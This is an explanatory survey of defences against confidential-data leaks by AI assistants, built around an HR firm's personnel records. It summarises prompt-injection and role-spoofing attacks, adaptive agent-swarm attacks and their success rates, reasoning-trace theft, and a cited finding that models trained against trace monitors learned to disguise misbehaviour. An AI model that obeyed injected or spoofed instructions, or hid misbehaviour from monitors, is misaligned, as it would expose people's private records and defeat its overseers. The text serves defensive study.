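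If no narrow answer is enough, a person can approve the message's release. In *APPA*, an approval covers one exact action and leaves every label in place. *Agent libOS* (2026) also ties each release to the sender, the recipient, the exact content and the versions of the source data, and allows it to be used only once. The director might approve an email to the recruiter that says "We need cover until 14 March." If the assistant then adds the reason for the absence, it has to ask again. The request should go to the director even when the manager started the task, because the manager has no right to release the record.

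*APPA* also allows a fixed rule or another model to give the approval, which saves time but removes human judgement. But Kolluri and colleagues warn that users who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. The director can probably read every email about absences if there are only one or two a day, but a large personnel department might not be able to.

Another way to limit label creep is to have labels record how much information an output carries about the protected data, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much one piece of text influences another. A system like that could let "Good morning" through, because the leave record had almost no effect on it. But its decision depends on an estimate and a threshold, and a wrong estimate can release a secret.

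### When a model approves the release

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that combines labels with a model's judgement. The labels come from existing records, such as an email's sender or a document's access list. Code intercepts every attempt to write or share. A summary of two records needs authorisation for both, as in FIDES.

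If the assistant has read protected records and the recipient is unknown, a separate language model decides whether the message may be sent. It receives only the protected records and the proposed message, not the outsider's conversation with the assistant, and returns "safe" or "blocked". Code calls this checker every time, so an outsider can't avoid the check by persuading the assistant that no secret is involved.

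Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed by the best system that relied on written instructions. The tests did not cover prompt injection. Shim and colleagues also replaced the checker with fixed answers to see how much the results depended on it. The leak figures below are for one of the attacks.

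| Checker's answer | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's judgement | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The middle row shows the worst case of label creep. These tasks didn't ask for any secrets, but every recipient was unknown, and in this test the data's owner never answered requests for consent. FlowSeal was useful only because a model released messages that the labels alone would have stopped. Its proof of confidentiality also relies on the model's judgment, since it holds unless the checker wrongly answers "safe".

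FlowSeal was also too cautious when sharing was right. In a version of the test where the owner would agree if asked, it asked for consent less often than the systems with written instructions or a model-based filter, and it delivered the information in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for those systems. At the firm, the director might have approved the email to the recruiter, but the assistant could give up before asking.

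### Fixed permissions for several users

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes a system for several people who share an assistant. Before any model runs, code uses the firm's declared policy to determine what each person may receive. If the manager claims to have the director's permission, the policy doesn't change. A language model then plans how to treat each request, and a separate worker model answers each person in its own context. Finally, code searches each answer for protected words and replaces any answer that contains them with a standard refusal.

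On Yang and colleagues' access tests, all four models got a perfect privacy score of 1.000 with this system. They also became more useful to authorised users, with utility rising from 0.60 to 0.99 for DeepSeek and from 0.26 to 0.59 for GPT-4.1 nano. A worker that deals with only one person seems to have less reason to refuse the director just because the manager is asking too. The system makes more model calls than a single assistant, but they run in parallel, and with DeepSeek the system took 11% less time.

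The privacy score is less impressive than it looks. The final check searches for exact strings, ignoring only capitalization, and only those same strings count as leaks in the score, so blocking them almost guarantees a perfect result. If the protected string is "84,000" and the worker writes "a bit over 80,000", the answer passes the check and doesn't count as a leak. Before the final check, DeepSeek's privacy score was 0.932, which suggests that some workers had secrets in view that their users weren't allowed to see.

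The standard refusal can also reveal the secret, as any selective refusal can, because it replaces an ordinary reply only when a worker has used protected words such as "under review". The firm could avoid this by giving each worker only what its user may read, but the design would then protect the secret by withholding it from the worker.

### A guard that reads the model's activations

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, don't track data or search text. Their filter looks at the model's activations while it processes a request, and tries to detect that the user wants something they shouldn't have. To build it, they collect activations from harmless and privacy-violating requests and fit a direction *w* that separates the two groups. For a new request with activations *a*, the software computes

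*s* = *a* · *w*

and refuses if *s* reaches a threshold τ. In a long conversation, it adds up the movement along such a direction from turn to turn, so it can catch someone who approaches a secret gradually. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per turn, while a separate guard model added about 380 milliseconds.

In a simulated insurance setting, the filter caught every attack in the test conversations within three turns. It did worse on requests that an attacker had split into harmless-looking pieces, where its accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. These requests covered forbidden content in general, such as hate speech and criminal advice, not only privacy attacks.

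NeuroFilter is a statistical guard because its threshold and direction come from examples. It blocks requests that resemble the bad examples closely enough, so it may miss a new kind of bad request. A label check blocks the recruiter however the request is worded, because the recruiter isn't on the list. NeuroFilter's perfect result in the insurance setting comes from only about 40 conversations. If half were attacks, a filter that misses one attack in ten would still have a 12% chance of catching all 20.

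The learned direction doesn't transfer well either. The directions for insurance and for appointment scheduling were almost unrelated, even within the same model, so the firm would need examples of its own personnel questions. Further training can shift the direction, and Das and Fioretto advise refitting the filter after each change. The filter also requires access to the model's activations, which a firm that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

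Even a perfect detector of bad intent would miss accidents. If the manager asks for the shift plan in good faith and the assistant writes "medical leave" in the team calendar, there is no hostile request to detect. A label check would stop that entry, because the team isn't on the list of people allowed to see the leave record. It would also stop "away until 14 March", unless the firm had labelled the date separately or someone had released it.

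## Which designs hold when an attacker injects instructions

A label check stops accidents and attacks in the same way, because its result doesn't depend on why a message was sent. Designs that rely on the model's judgement are more vulnerable to attacks than to accidents, since a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV can keep rewording it until some version works. Better training reduces the damage by making the model obey such instructions less often, and keeping data out of its input limits what it can reveal when it does obey.

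### Three tests of models under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Most of these had reportedly stopped almost all attacks in earlier tests, but those tests mainly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used software that kept revising an attack in response to the model's behaviour, and ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

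Two of the defences mark or repeat the trusted instructions so that the model doesn't lose track of them. Fixed attacks had beaten them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected commands, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack. Four other defences use a separate model to detect attacks. The adaptive attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

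Some of the twelve defences were built to stop jailbreaks rather than injection. All of them rely on a model to ignore or recognise the attack. None keeps data away from the model or uses code to check where data is going, so the results are evidence against discretion and model-based guards but don't test the other designs.

The next test was closer to the firm's problem because the attacker was after secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three credentials in a model's instructions and had a second model try to extract them. The attacker wrote as the user, so it resembled a prying manager more than a candidate with a doctored CV. It sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the replies, and made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

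Five defences each failed badly when used alone. Screening the user's messages for attacks lasted 39 rounds, and a rule against revealing credentials lasted 49. Repeating the security rules before and after the user's text lasted longest, at 277 rounds. The failures came suddenly, after long stretches in which almost nothing leaked, so a firm that tested for only 25 rounds would have thought most of the defences were fairly strong.

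Only the configurations with an output filter, which faced 15,000 attacks, leaked nothing. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the model's instructions. As in the Harness-MU tests, though, both the filter and the scoring detected only exact copies. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that neither would catch a paraphrased or encoded secret, so the result applies better to passwords than to personnel notes. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

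They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, which slightly overstates the result for the combination of all the defences except the output filter. That combination leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst leak scored 0.1 and a single credential would have scored 0.3, so it revealed other parts of the instructions but no exact copy of a credential.

All these tests used models that are now old. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks that people devised for a public competition worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The paper then shows that human attacks had become too weak a test. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and copying one another's best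 attempts. The agents could query the target model up to 320 times. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
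| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

In each of 100 invented scenarios, the attacker tried to get the model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked it to book a tutor. Because the calls were harmless, the test measured the model's ability to ignore instructions from the wrong source rather than its ability to recognise harm. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside its Gemini models.

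Both conditions probably make the models look more vulnerable to data theft than a finished product would be. A model that readily records a blood pressure reading may still refuse to send salaries to a stranger. But in a smaller test that left outside safeguards on, an attacker limited to 25 queries still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

### What one success is worth

Suppose the firm holds 200 personnel records, including those of applicants and former staff, and the shift plan needs three of them. If an injection succeeds with probability *p* and exposes all *n* records within the model's reach, the expected number of exposed records is *p* × *n*. Gemini 4 Argon's failure rate at 150 queries, 13%, gives

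0.13 × 200 = 26

for a model that holds every record, and

0.13 × 3 = 0.39

for a model that receives only three. At the full budget the failure rate is 34%, and the figures rise to 68 and 1.02.

This illustration assumes that a successful attacker gets everything within reach, that all records matter equally, and that the amount of data a model holds doesn't affect how easily it obeys an attacker. It also uses a failure rate for harmless tool calls as the rate for theft. The 13% is the share of scenarios the attacker cracked within 150 tries, not the chance that a single CV succeeds. A candidate can't send the firm 150 CVs, but they could practise on the same public model.

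The expected loss of 26 records is an average over an 87% chance of losing none and a 13% chance of losing all 200. If the one record the candidate wants is among the three, giving the model less data doesn't protect that record.

The ratio between the designs is more reliable than the totals because *p* cancels out. The model with 200 records exposes about 67 times as many as the model with three. To reduce its expected loss to 0.39 records, it would have to resist 99.8% of attacks instead of 87%.

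The same calculation shows why access matters as much as input.

| Set-up | Records within the attacker's reach | Expected exposure at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Model holds 200 records and has instructions to be discreet | 200 | 26 |
| Model holds three records and has no database login | 3 | 0.39 |
| Model holds three records and has a login to all 200 | 200 | 26 |
| Model holds 200 records, but code blocks messages to anyone not entitled to them | 0 | 0 |

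The last row describes label checks like those in FIDES. The injection may still take over the model, but the checks block the email to the candidate. The zero depends on the labels being right and the checks covering every channel through which information can leave, including replies. It also excludes what the candidate could infer from the assistant's choice of actions.

If a model decides whether to release the message, as in FlowSeal, the zero no longer holds. A hijacked assistant could word the message to get past that model, much as the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study got past model-based detectors.

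### Planted text that reaches the filter

The 0.39 figure also depends on the filter choosing the three records correctly. If it wrongly passed on 1% of the other 197, the model would hold about five, and the expected exposure would rise to about 0.65. An ordinary mistake of this size does the firm little harm, but an attack on the filter could do much more, because the filter can read all 200 records.

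Bagdasarian and colleagues' minimiser avoids this by running before the outsider says anything, as long as the user's task and the stored profile are trustworthy. If the director pastes a recruiter's email into the task, the minimiser does read an outsider's words.

Planted text in the archive could also disable Al Masoud and colleagues' redactor. The system joins the retrieved passages into a single text before redacting them, so an instruction in a cover letter could affect how the redactor treats the director's note beside it. If the firm redacted each document in a separate call, the instruction could disable redaction only for the cover letter itself.

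Restricting what the redactor can write also restricts what an attacker can do. In the extractive version, the model returns only a list of phrases to hide, and code then removes them. An attacker who takes over that model can make it hide too little or too much, but can't make it add new text to the document, as they could if the redactor rephrased whole passages.

One planted passage can contain instructions for both the filter and the answering model, which reads whatever the filter leaves in. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a target model with detectors in front of it, a single text often got past both. If an injection beat the filter and the answering model 13% of the time each, and those failures were independent, it would beat both only 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time. Because the same passage can beat both, the true figure could be much closer to 13%.

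An attacker can also get around the filter by asking for more information. Bagdasarian and colleagues propose escalating such requests to the user, which takes the decision away from the model but lets the attacker try to deceive the user instead. The director might well approve a request for an employee's date of birth if it appears to come from the pension provider.

### Claiming to be someone else

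If a model uses a person's role to decide what to reveal, an attacker may find it easier to give the model a false role than to persuade it to break its rule. For example, the manager could claim to be the HR director.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested this kind of claim on five models. When a user claimed to have helped develop the model, all five replied that they couldn't verify it. The user then asked each model to devise a test. Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked questions but still said that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The user's answers came from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

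The false identity didn't get the user any extra access. Qwen and Mistral responded that it gave the user no new permissions, and Llama still refused to reveal keys and server names. This is only partly reassuring, because these models were not using the role to decide who could see which records. A discreet HR assistant does use it that way, and the manager knows enough about the director's work to answer identity-check questions about it. Abbas and Xu conclude that identity must come from a separate security system and that nothing in the conversation should be able to change it.

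A model trained to answer by role, like that of Srivastav and colleagues, is therefore only as safe as the login system. A model that knows less also depends on the login, which determines which records the software loads. If the software has loaded only the manager's three records, the assistant can reveal only those three, even if it mistakes the user for the director.

Even after a correct login, the session can contain text that the logged-in person didn't write. While the director is logged in, for example, the assistant may read a CV that imitates a message from the director. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) calls this role spoofing. Software marks the start of each message with special symbols that an outsider can't reproduce, so a model could always use them to identify where a message came from. But in practice, models also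 rely on writing style and on formatting that resembles those symbols.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) shows that style can strongly affect which role a model assigns to text. The researchers labelled a whole conversation, including the model's own replies, as the user's, then measured which role the model's activations assigned to each part. Text written in the assistant's style scored an average of 92% for "assistant" and 1% for "user", so the labels had almost no influence.

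Edelman and colleagues tested what an attacker gains from this. The user gave an assistant one ordinary office task, and a document the assistant read contained another, disguised as the user's own request. Both tasks came from the same pool, so the planted one looked no more suspicious than the real one. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted task 72.5% of the time, and every other model tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, did so more than 95% of the time.

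A second test included some plainly harmful tasks, which models often refused no matter who asked. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of these when they came from the real user and 29.7% when they came from disguised text, so it obeyed the disguised text about as often as the user. The attackers in these tests could insert any characters. A mail or document tool that strips out suspicious formatting would make the attack harder.

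At the firm, instructions disguised as a CV could direct the assistant with the director's authority. Telling the assistant to be discreet would not prevent this, because the director is allowed to see everything. The firm can avoid the problem by having the CVs read in a session without personnel data. If the director approves requests by typing "yes" in the chat, planted text may also be able to supply the "yes", but it cannot press a button outside the conversation.

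### Fetching what the filter removed

Giving the model three records but a login that reaches all 200, as in the third row of the exposure table, is probably a common mistake. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that broad permissions turn one compromised step into access far beyond the original request.

An attacker may not need to inject an instruction to extract sensitive information. Cheong and colleagues tested agents that searched other sources to complete a web form, where the attacker controlled only the form's fields, help text and error messages. In the product-return task, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing extra when the material it was permitted to use covered every required field. When that material lacked one required field, the model's score for excess disclosure rose to 58.1%, where 100% would mean disclosing every sensitive category.

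Some models don't search for missing information. In a job application task, three models invented an email address instead, which protected the applicant's files but made the application invalid. In a travel task, several models disclosed more when nothing was missing, apparently because they then focused more on the form's suggestions. So supplying the missing field is a good but incomplete precaution.

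Instructions were a poor substitute for removing access. When Cheong and colleagues told agents which sources to use and to leave other fields blank, 77% of completed tasks still involved unauthorised disclosure. Checking each field just before submission removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering the completion rate any further.

The firm can also take away tools that a task doesn't need. Past use doesn't reliably show which tools are needed, because agents often use a tool just because it is available. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead removed tools in a simulated environment and checked whether the agent could still finish the task. One task was to find the cause of a failed software release and file a report. Agents used the command line in 31% of runs, but they did just as well without it. Without the tool for reading files, their success rate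 fell from 93% to 5%.

Choosing tools this way cut the average number available from 45.7 to 9.9, while task success fell only from 79.4% to 78.2%. In 486 injection tests, agents with every tool carried out at least one high-risk action 58.2% of the time, compared with 6.1% for agents with the reduced set. The models were old, and newer ones would probably follow fewer injected instructions in both conditions. But Luo and colleagues limited the tools without making the models any better at resisting injections, and an agent without a mail tool can't email the salaries even if it tries to follow the attacker's instructions.

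Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that needed a high-risk tool. The firm will have the same problem with the director's letters to the recruiter, because that session has to send mail. It therefore shouldn't also have access to the salary database.

### Are better-trained models closing the gap?

Training has helped. Against the same strong attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 150 queries in 3% of scenarios, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in 87%. Argon also resisted every attack by the three Flash models when they were limited to 150 queries.

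Attackers improve too, however. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of the time when the attacker was a copy of itself, but only 34% when it was Argon. It may be fairer to test each model against an attacker of its own generation. On that measure, resistance rose from 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 82% for its first successor, then went to 73% and 87% for the next two. Defence has improved relative to attack within this family, but most of the gain came in the first step.

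Even the 87% may be too high, because in most runs the attackers worked from a fixed list of strategies. When Kurakin and colleagues let Argon start with no list and record what worked as it moved from one scenario to the next, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 34% to 5%. They did not report the same test against Argon itself. The three models with downloadable weights resisted Argon's attacks at most 5% of the time. A firm that runs such a model on its own machines to keep data from an outside provider may therefore be more exposed to injection.

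Training also tends to protect best against the kinds of attack it covers. Almheiri and colleagues found that a small role-aware model resisted 87% of attempts to override its rules when it had been trained on such attempts, and 70% when it hadn't. Edelman and colleagues trained a model to ignore planted text that merely sounded like the user, but it still mistook text that copied the format of a user's message for the real thing. They had more success with a detector that reads the model's activations and flags when the model mistakes part of a document for the user's words. A firm that rents its model usually can't install either this kind of detector or NeuroFilter.

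Better training lowers *p* for every design, so the ratio stays at 67 to 1 but the difference in the average number of records exposed shrinks. If an injection succeeded once in a thousand attempts, the model with 200 records would expose 0.2 on average and the model with three would expose 0.003. The firm might accept that difference for holiday dates if having all 200 records made the assistant more useful. For salaries and diagnoses, it would still be accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt of exposing all 200 records at once, and attackers can try repeatedly.

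## Leaks through reasoning and through ordinary answers

A model that ignores every injected instruction can still reveal the salary. It may write the figure in its reasoning trace and then refuse to state it in its answer, or its answers on other subjects may vary slightly depending on the figure. Neither leak requires an attacker, and a filter that searches final answers for "84,000" would miss both.

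### What models write before they refuse

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with downloadable weights on a rebuilt version of the test that Bagdasarian and colleagues had used for their minimiser. Each of the 4,160 prompts gave a model one profile, one task and a question about one field. The instructions told the model to withhold what the task didn't call for and to write placeholders instead of private values while it reasoned.

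Seven of the eight reasoning models used the placeholders in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used them in 5%. The models wrote out at least one private value in 19% to 78% of traces.

The researchers read a sample of these leaks and found that about three quarters were plain recall. For example, a model that had to decide whether to share someone's age began by writing the age down. At the firm, a model would probably write that the employee earns 84,000, consider whether the manager may know this, and then refuse.

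Green and colleagues also made three of the models reason for longer. Whenever a model was about to stop early, software replaced the end of its reasoning with a phrase such as "But, wait," and let it continue. As the reasoning traces grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens (words or parts of words), the privacy of the answers rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the models used private data in their traces 12.35 points more often.

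Two of the three models also shared less of the information that the task required, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, and the third hardly changed, so the extra caution wasn't better judgement. Green and colleagues think that the repeated prompts to continue made the models reconsider and share less of everything, so a model that reasons at length without such prompting might behave differently. Reasoning models also weren't always more discreet in their answers than ordinary ones. All four reasoning models built on Qwen 2.5 32B leaked more than the original did, one of them by 27 points.

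A reasoning trace can also end up in the answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give a user's age, then resumed its reasoning in the visible reply and stated that the user was 41. Models reasoned in their answers like this in 5.55% of outputs on average, and the worst model did so in 26.4%. A short injected instruction could also make models repeat their traces. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed a private value that a similar attack on the model's instructions had not.

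### Taking private values out of the trace

Explicitly telling a model not to repeat personal data while reasoning doesn't seem to work. Otroshi Shahreza (2026) added such an instruction in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, and it made no significant difference for any of the newer open models he tested.

Software can instead mask the values after the model reasons and before it answers. When Green and colleagues tried this, the answers became 3.13 points more private on average, but the models' usefulness fell by 8.13 points. Masking did not change the privacy of the answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, because both models took personal data from the original profile rather than from the trace. Masking also needs a detector to find the private values. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared fixed rules, small classifiers and language models as detectors,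 and none worked best for every model.

Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, steer the model's activations before it starts to reason, much as PERMIT does for permissions. They collect the activations *h* at the last piece of the input, for prompts that led to a leak in the trace and for prompts that didn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

*d* = (mean of *h* with a leak − mean of *h* without) ÷ length of that difference

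For a new prompt, they change the activations once, in the model's final layer:

*h′* = *h* + λ*d*

Since *d* points towards leaking, λ has to be negative to move the model away from it. They choose the size of λ on a separate set of examples. The method needs no retraining, and the firm could adjust λ if the model became less useful.

| Model | Traces that leaked, before | Traces that leaked, after | Usefulness, before | Usefulness, after |
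|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0.758 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0.106 | 0.109 |

The reductions of 18.2%, 17.9% and 31.2% that Batra and colleagues report are relative to the starting rates. Nearly six in ten of QwQ's traces still leaked. The smallest model had the largest relative reduction, but its usefulness was so low to begin with that it may have leaked little mainly because it rarely did the task properly.

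Training has achieved more. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a leaky trace as a failure to follow instructions. They trained models on school maths problems with instructions about how to reason, such as writing the reasoning as a list or in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the training examples concerned privacy. Because this training made traces follow instructions better but answers follow them worse, one adapter produces the trace, and software then swaps it for another that produces the answer.

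The gains averaged about 22 percentage points across six models on two privacy tests, and the largest was 51.9. Some models became worse at their tasks. The tests detected only exact copies of the annotated secrets, so a trace that described the salary as "in the mid-eighties" would have passed.

Developers read traces to catch misbehaviour, so they have a reason not to clean them up too thoroughly. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained against a monitor of their traces learned to disguise misbehaviour instead of stopping it. They argue that their training avoids this risk because it involves no monitor and doesn't suppress any particular behaviour. Still, a trace without names or figures would make it harder to find out why an assistant sent the wrong record to the wrong person.

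### Who can read a trace

If the firm runs a model on its own machines, the reasoning trace is ordinary text in its logs, and the chat window may display it too. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in its final answers but exposed records in half of its replies once he counted the reasoning. With Gemma 4 31B the figure was only 3%, so a firm can avoid most of the problem by choosing its model well. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) also found traces containing sensitive conclusions that the final answers left out.

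Fewer people can read a hosted model's reasoning trace, since a company like OpenAI shows customers a summary at most. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes configurations in which the customer's software receives the reasoning encrypted and sends it back with the next request. The manager can't read the encrypted trace, but the model can still use it in a later turn. A summary could also repeat a private value if the trace contains one.

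*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. In 4.9% of 6,708 agent sessions that people had published online, the hidden reasoning contained a real sensitive item, such as a password. Some of these items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Many were in the reasoning because users had asked the model to clean up a session before sharing it, and the model listed the private values it needed to remove. The attacks stopped working after Panfilov and colleagues told the companies.

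Reasoning traces may also retain information from a record after the record itself is removed. Otroshi Shahreza let models reason about someone's record, then removed the record but kept the trace in the conversation, and asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. Most of the other models did so rarely or never. If the firm passes a conversation from the director's session to the manager's, it therefore has to remove the reasoning as well as the files. Deleting or restricting traces is ordinary data protection that the firm can do without relying on the model, but it can't do the same with the answers because the manager has to read them.

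### Answers worked out from a secret

An answer can depend on a record without containing any word or number from it. Otroshi Shahreza placed the records of three invented people in a model's instructions and told it to discuss each record only with the person concerned. A logged-in user then asked for things the model would have to work out from someone else's record, such as the age difference between the user and the other person, or whether the other person had a mental-health diagnosis. To distinguish disclosure from lucky guessing, he repeated each question with one field changed so that the right answer changed too.

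Without reasoning, the models got both versions right in 2% to 26% of pairs. With reasoning, Apertus 8B reached 91%, Qwen3 8B 75% and Qwen3 32B 69%. Qwen3 32B's leaks in response to direct requests fell from 13% to 1% with reasoning. A firm that tested it only with direct requests would conclude that reasoning had made it almost perfectly discreet, and would miss that it had become much better at answering indirect ones. The two Gemma 4 models, by contrast, almost stopped answering the indirect questions when they reasoned.

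Refusals varied with the record too. Qwen3 32B refused to answer the mental-health question for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and for 25% of those who didn't. Suppose the person asking thinks there is a one in ten chance of such a diagnosis. A refusal raises it to

0.1 × 0.75 ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 25%

The model had checked the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding to refuse. This kind of selective refusal therefore happens even when no one has written a rule requiring it.

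### Stories written around a hidden word

The user asked about the secret in those tests, but in the story test by Holtzman and West, the request had nothing to do with it. The secret was one of 15 words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", and each story was five to eight paragraphs long. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described finding a slender stringed instrument with a warm amber glow.

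The researchers gave models either a milder instruction not to mention the word or hint at it, or a stronger one to actively hide it by avoiding any theme, image or phrase that someone might associate with it. The reader that had to match a word to one of two stories was usually another copy of the same model. The last column shows how often a reader could name the exact word within 20 guesses when the writer had the milder instruction.

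| Writer | Right story picked, told not to reveal | Right story picked, told to hide actively | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
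| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the figures far below that in the middle column also show that the stories leak information. A reader who is wrong 75% of the time could be right 75% of the time by choosing the other story. For GPT-5.4, choosing the other story would be right 91.2% of the time. When hiding "patience", Opus wrote about a furious man who smashed a plate and drove off at over ninety miles an hour. That story was so far from patience that the reader thought the other one was about it. Only DeepSeek came close to writing stories that revealed nothing under this instruction.

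But a reader has to know when to reverse the choice. Holtzman and West tried telling readers to look for subjects that a story seemed to avoid. This raised the score to 59.5% for Opus and 69.8% for Grok, but the other models tested this way stayed below 50%. Active hiding also made it much harder to name the word outright, with successes falling from 45 in 210 attempts to 2. Active hiding protects a secret fairly well from someone who has no idea what it is, but not from someone who has two possibilities in mind, like the manager wondering whether the post is at risk.

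Sonnet revealed one secret word by omission. When told to actively hide a word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. But when the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Nobody would notice anything from that story alone, but someone who had read the others could easily work out the word.

Short jokes leaked nothing measurable. Readers picked the right joke between 46% and 55% of the time, because the models told a few stock jokes regardless of the secret. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. How much a text leaks seems to depend on how many choices it leaves open. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since five-paragraph essays were almost as long as the stories but leaked clearly only with Llama. A shift plan with fixed columns leaves few choices open, like a stock joke. An appraisal or a farewell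 speech is more like a story, and a plan with a free column for remarks falls somewhere in between.

Asking for secrecy did reduce leakage in some models. Without that instruction, readers matched the stories of four of the five main models almost perfectly. The milder instruction lowered the match rate by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, but readers matched Opus's stories 78% of the time with or without it. Holtzman and West also gave models a decoy word to concentrate on. With Llama, this moved nearly all the leakage to the decoy, and readers detected the real word only 51% of the time. A firm would find this hard to copy because it would need a believable decoy for every confidential fact.

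These tests involved single words in creative writing, which is very different from personnel work. The leakage was also weaker with ordinary nouns from a frequency list, where the top score was 69.5%. Opus could detect the leaked words in DeepSeek's stories even better than DeepSeek could, so the signal is in the text and isn't limited to copies of one model.

### The number that never comes up

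Fairoze and colleagues used random numbers as secrets instead of words, which let them measure how much of a secret leaks. They told each of eight models to keep a number confidential, then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of 20 random two-digit numbers. For each model and each length of secret, they drew 1,000 secret numbers and collected ten replies per request. They trained small language models, called decoders, to read the replies and give a probability for each digit of the secret, then tested the decoders on examples held back from training.

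The two models that leaked every two-digit secret, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also leaked longer ones. With four digits, the best decoder recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini. Reaching 82% required an attacker who adapted each request to the digits already found. With requests fixed in advance, the figure for Opus was also 44%. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits, from Gemini, compared with 10% for guessing. With GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoders did no better than guessing on secrets of four or more digits.

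Their other measure is how much uncertainty remains after the attack. If the decoder gives the true first digit a probability *q*₁ and the true second digit *q*₂, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

−log₂ *q*₁ − log₂ *q*₂

averaged over the test secrets. An attacker who knows nothing gives each digit 0.1, which comes to 3.32 + 3.32 = 6.64 bits, or 100 equally likely numbers. For Gemini, the uncertainty fell to 0.54 bits, as if fewer than two numbers were still possible. For Opus it fell only to 2.06 bits, equivalent to about four numbers, even though the best decoder always picked the right one. The measure counts confidence as well as correctness. A decoder that gives each true digit a probability of 0.5 and every other digit less will always choose correctly, yet it leaves two bits of uncertainty.

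Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is avoidance, which they call suppression. A model that has to protect 42 writes 42 less often than it otherwise would. They measure this as

suppression = 1 − (how often the secret appears ÷ how often it would appear by chance)

A given two-digit number would appear 1% of the time by chance. Opus had a suppression of 0.63, so the protected number made up about 0.37% of the two-digit numbers it wrote.

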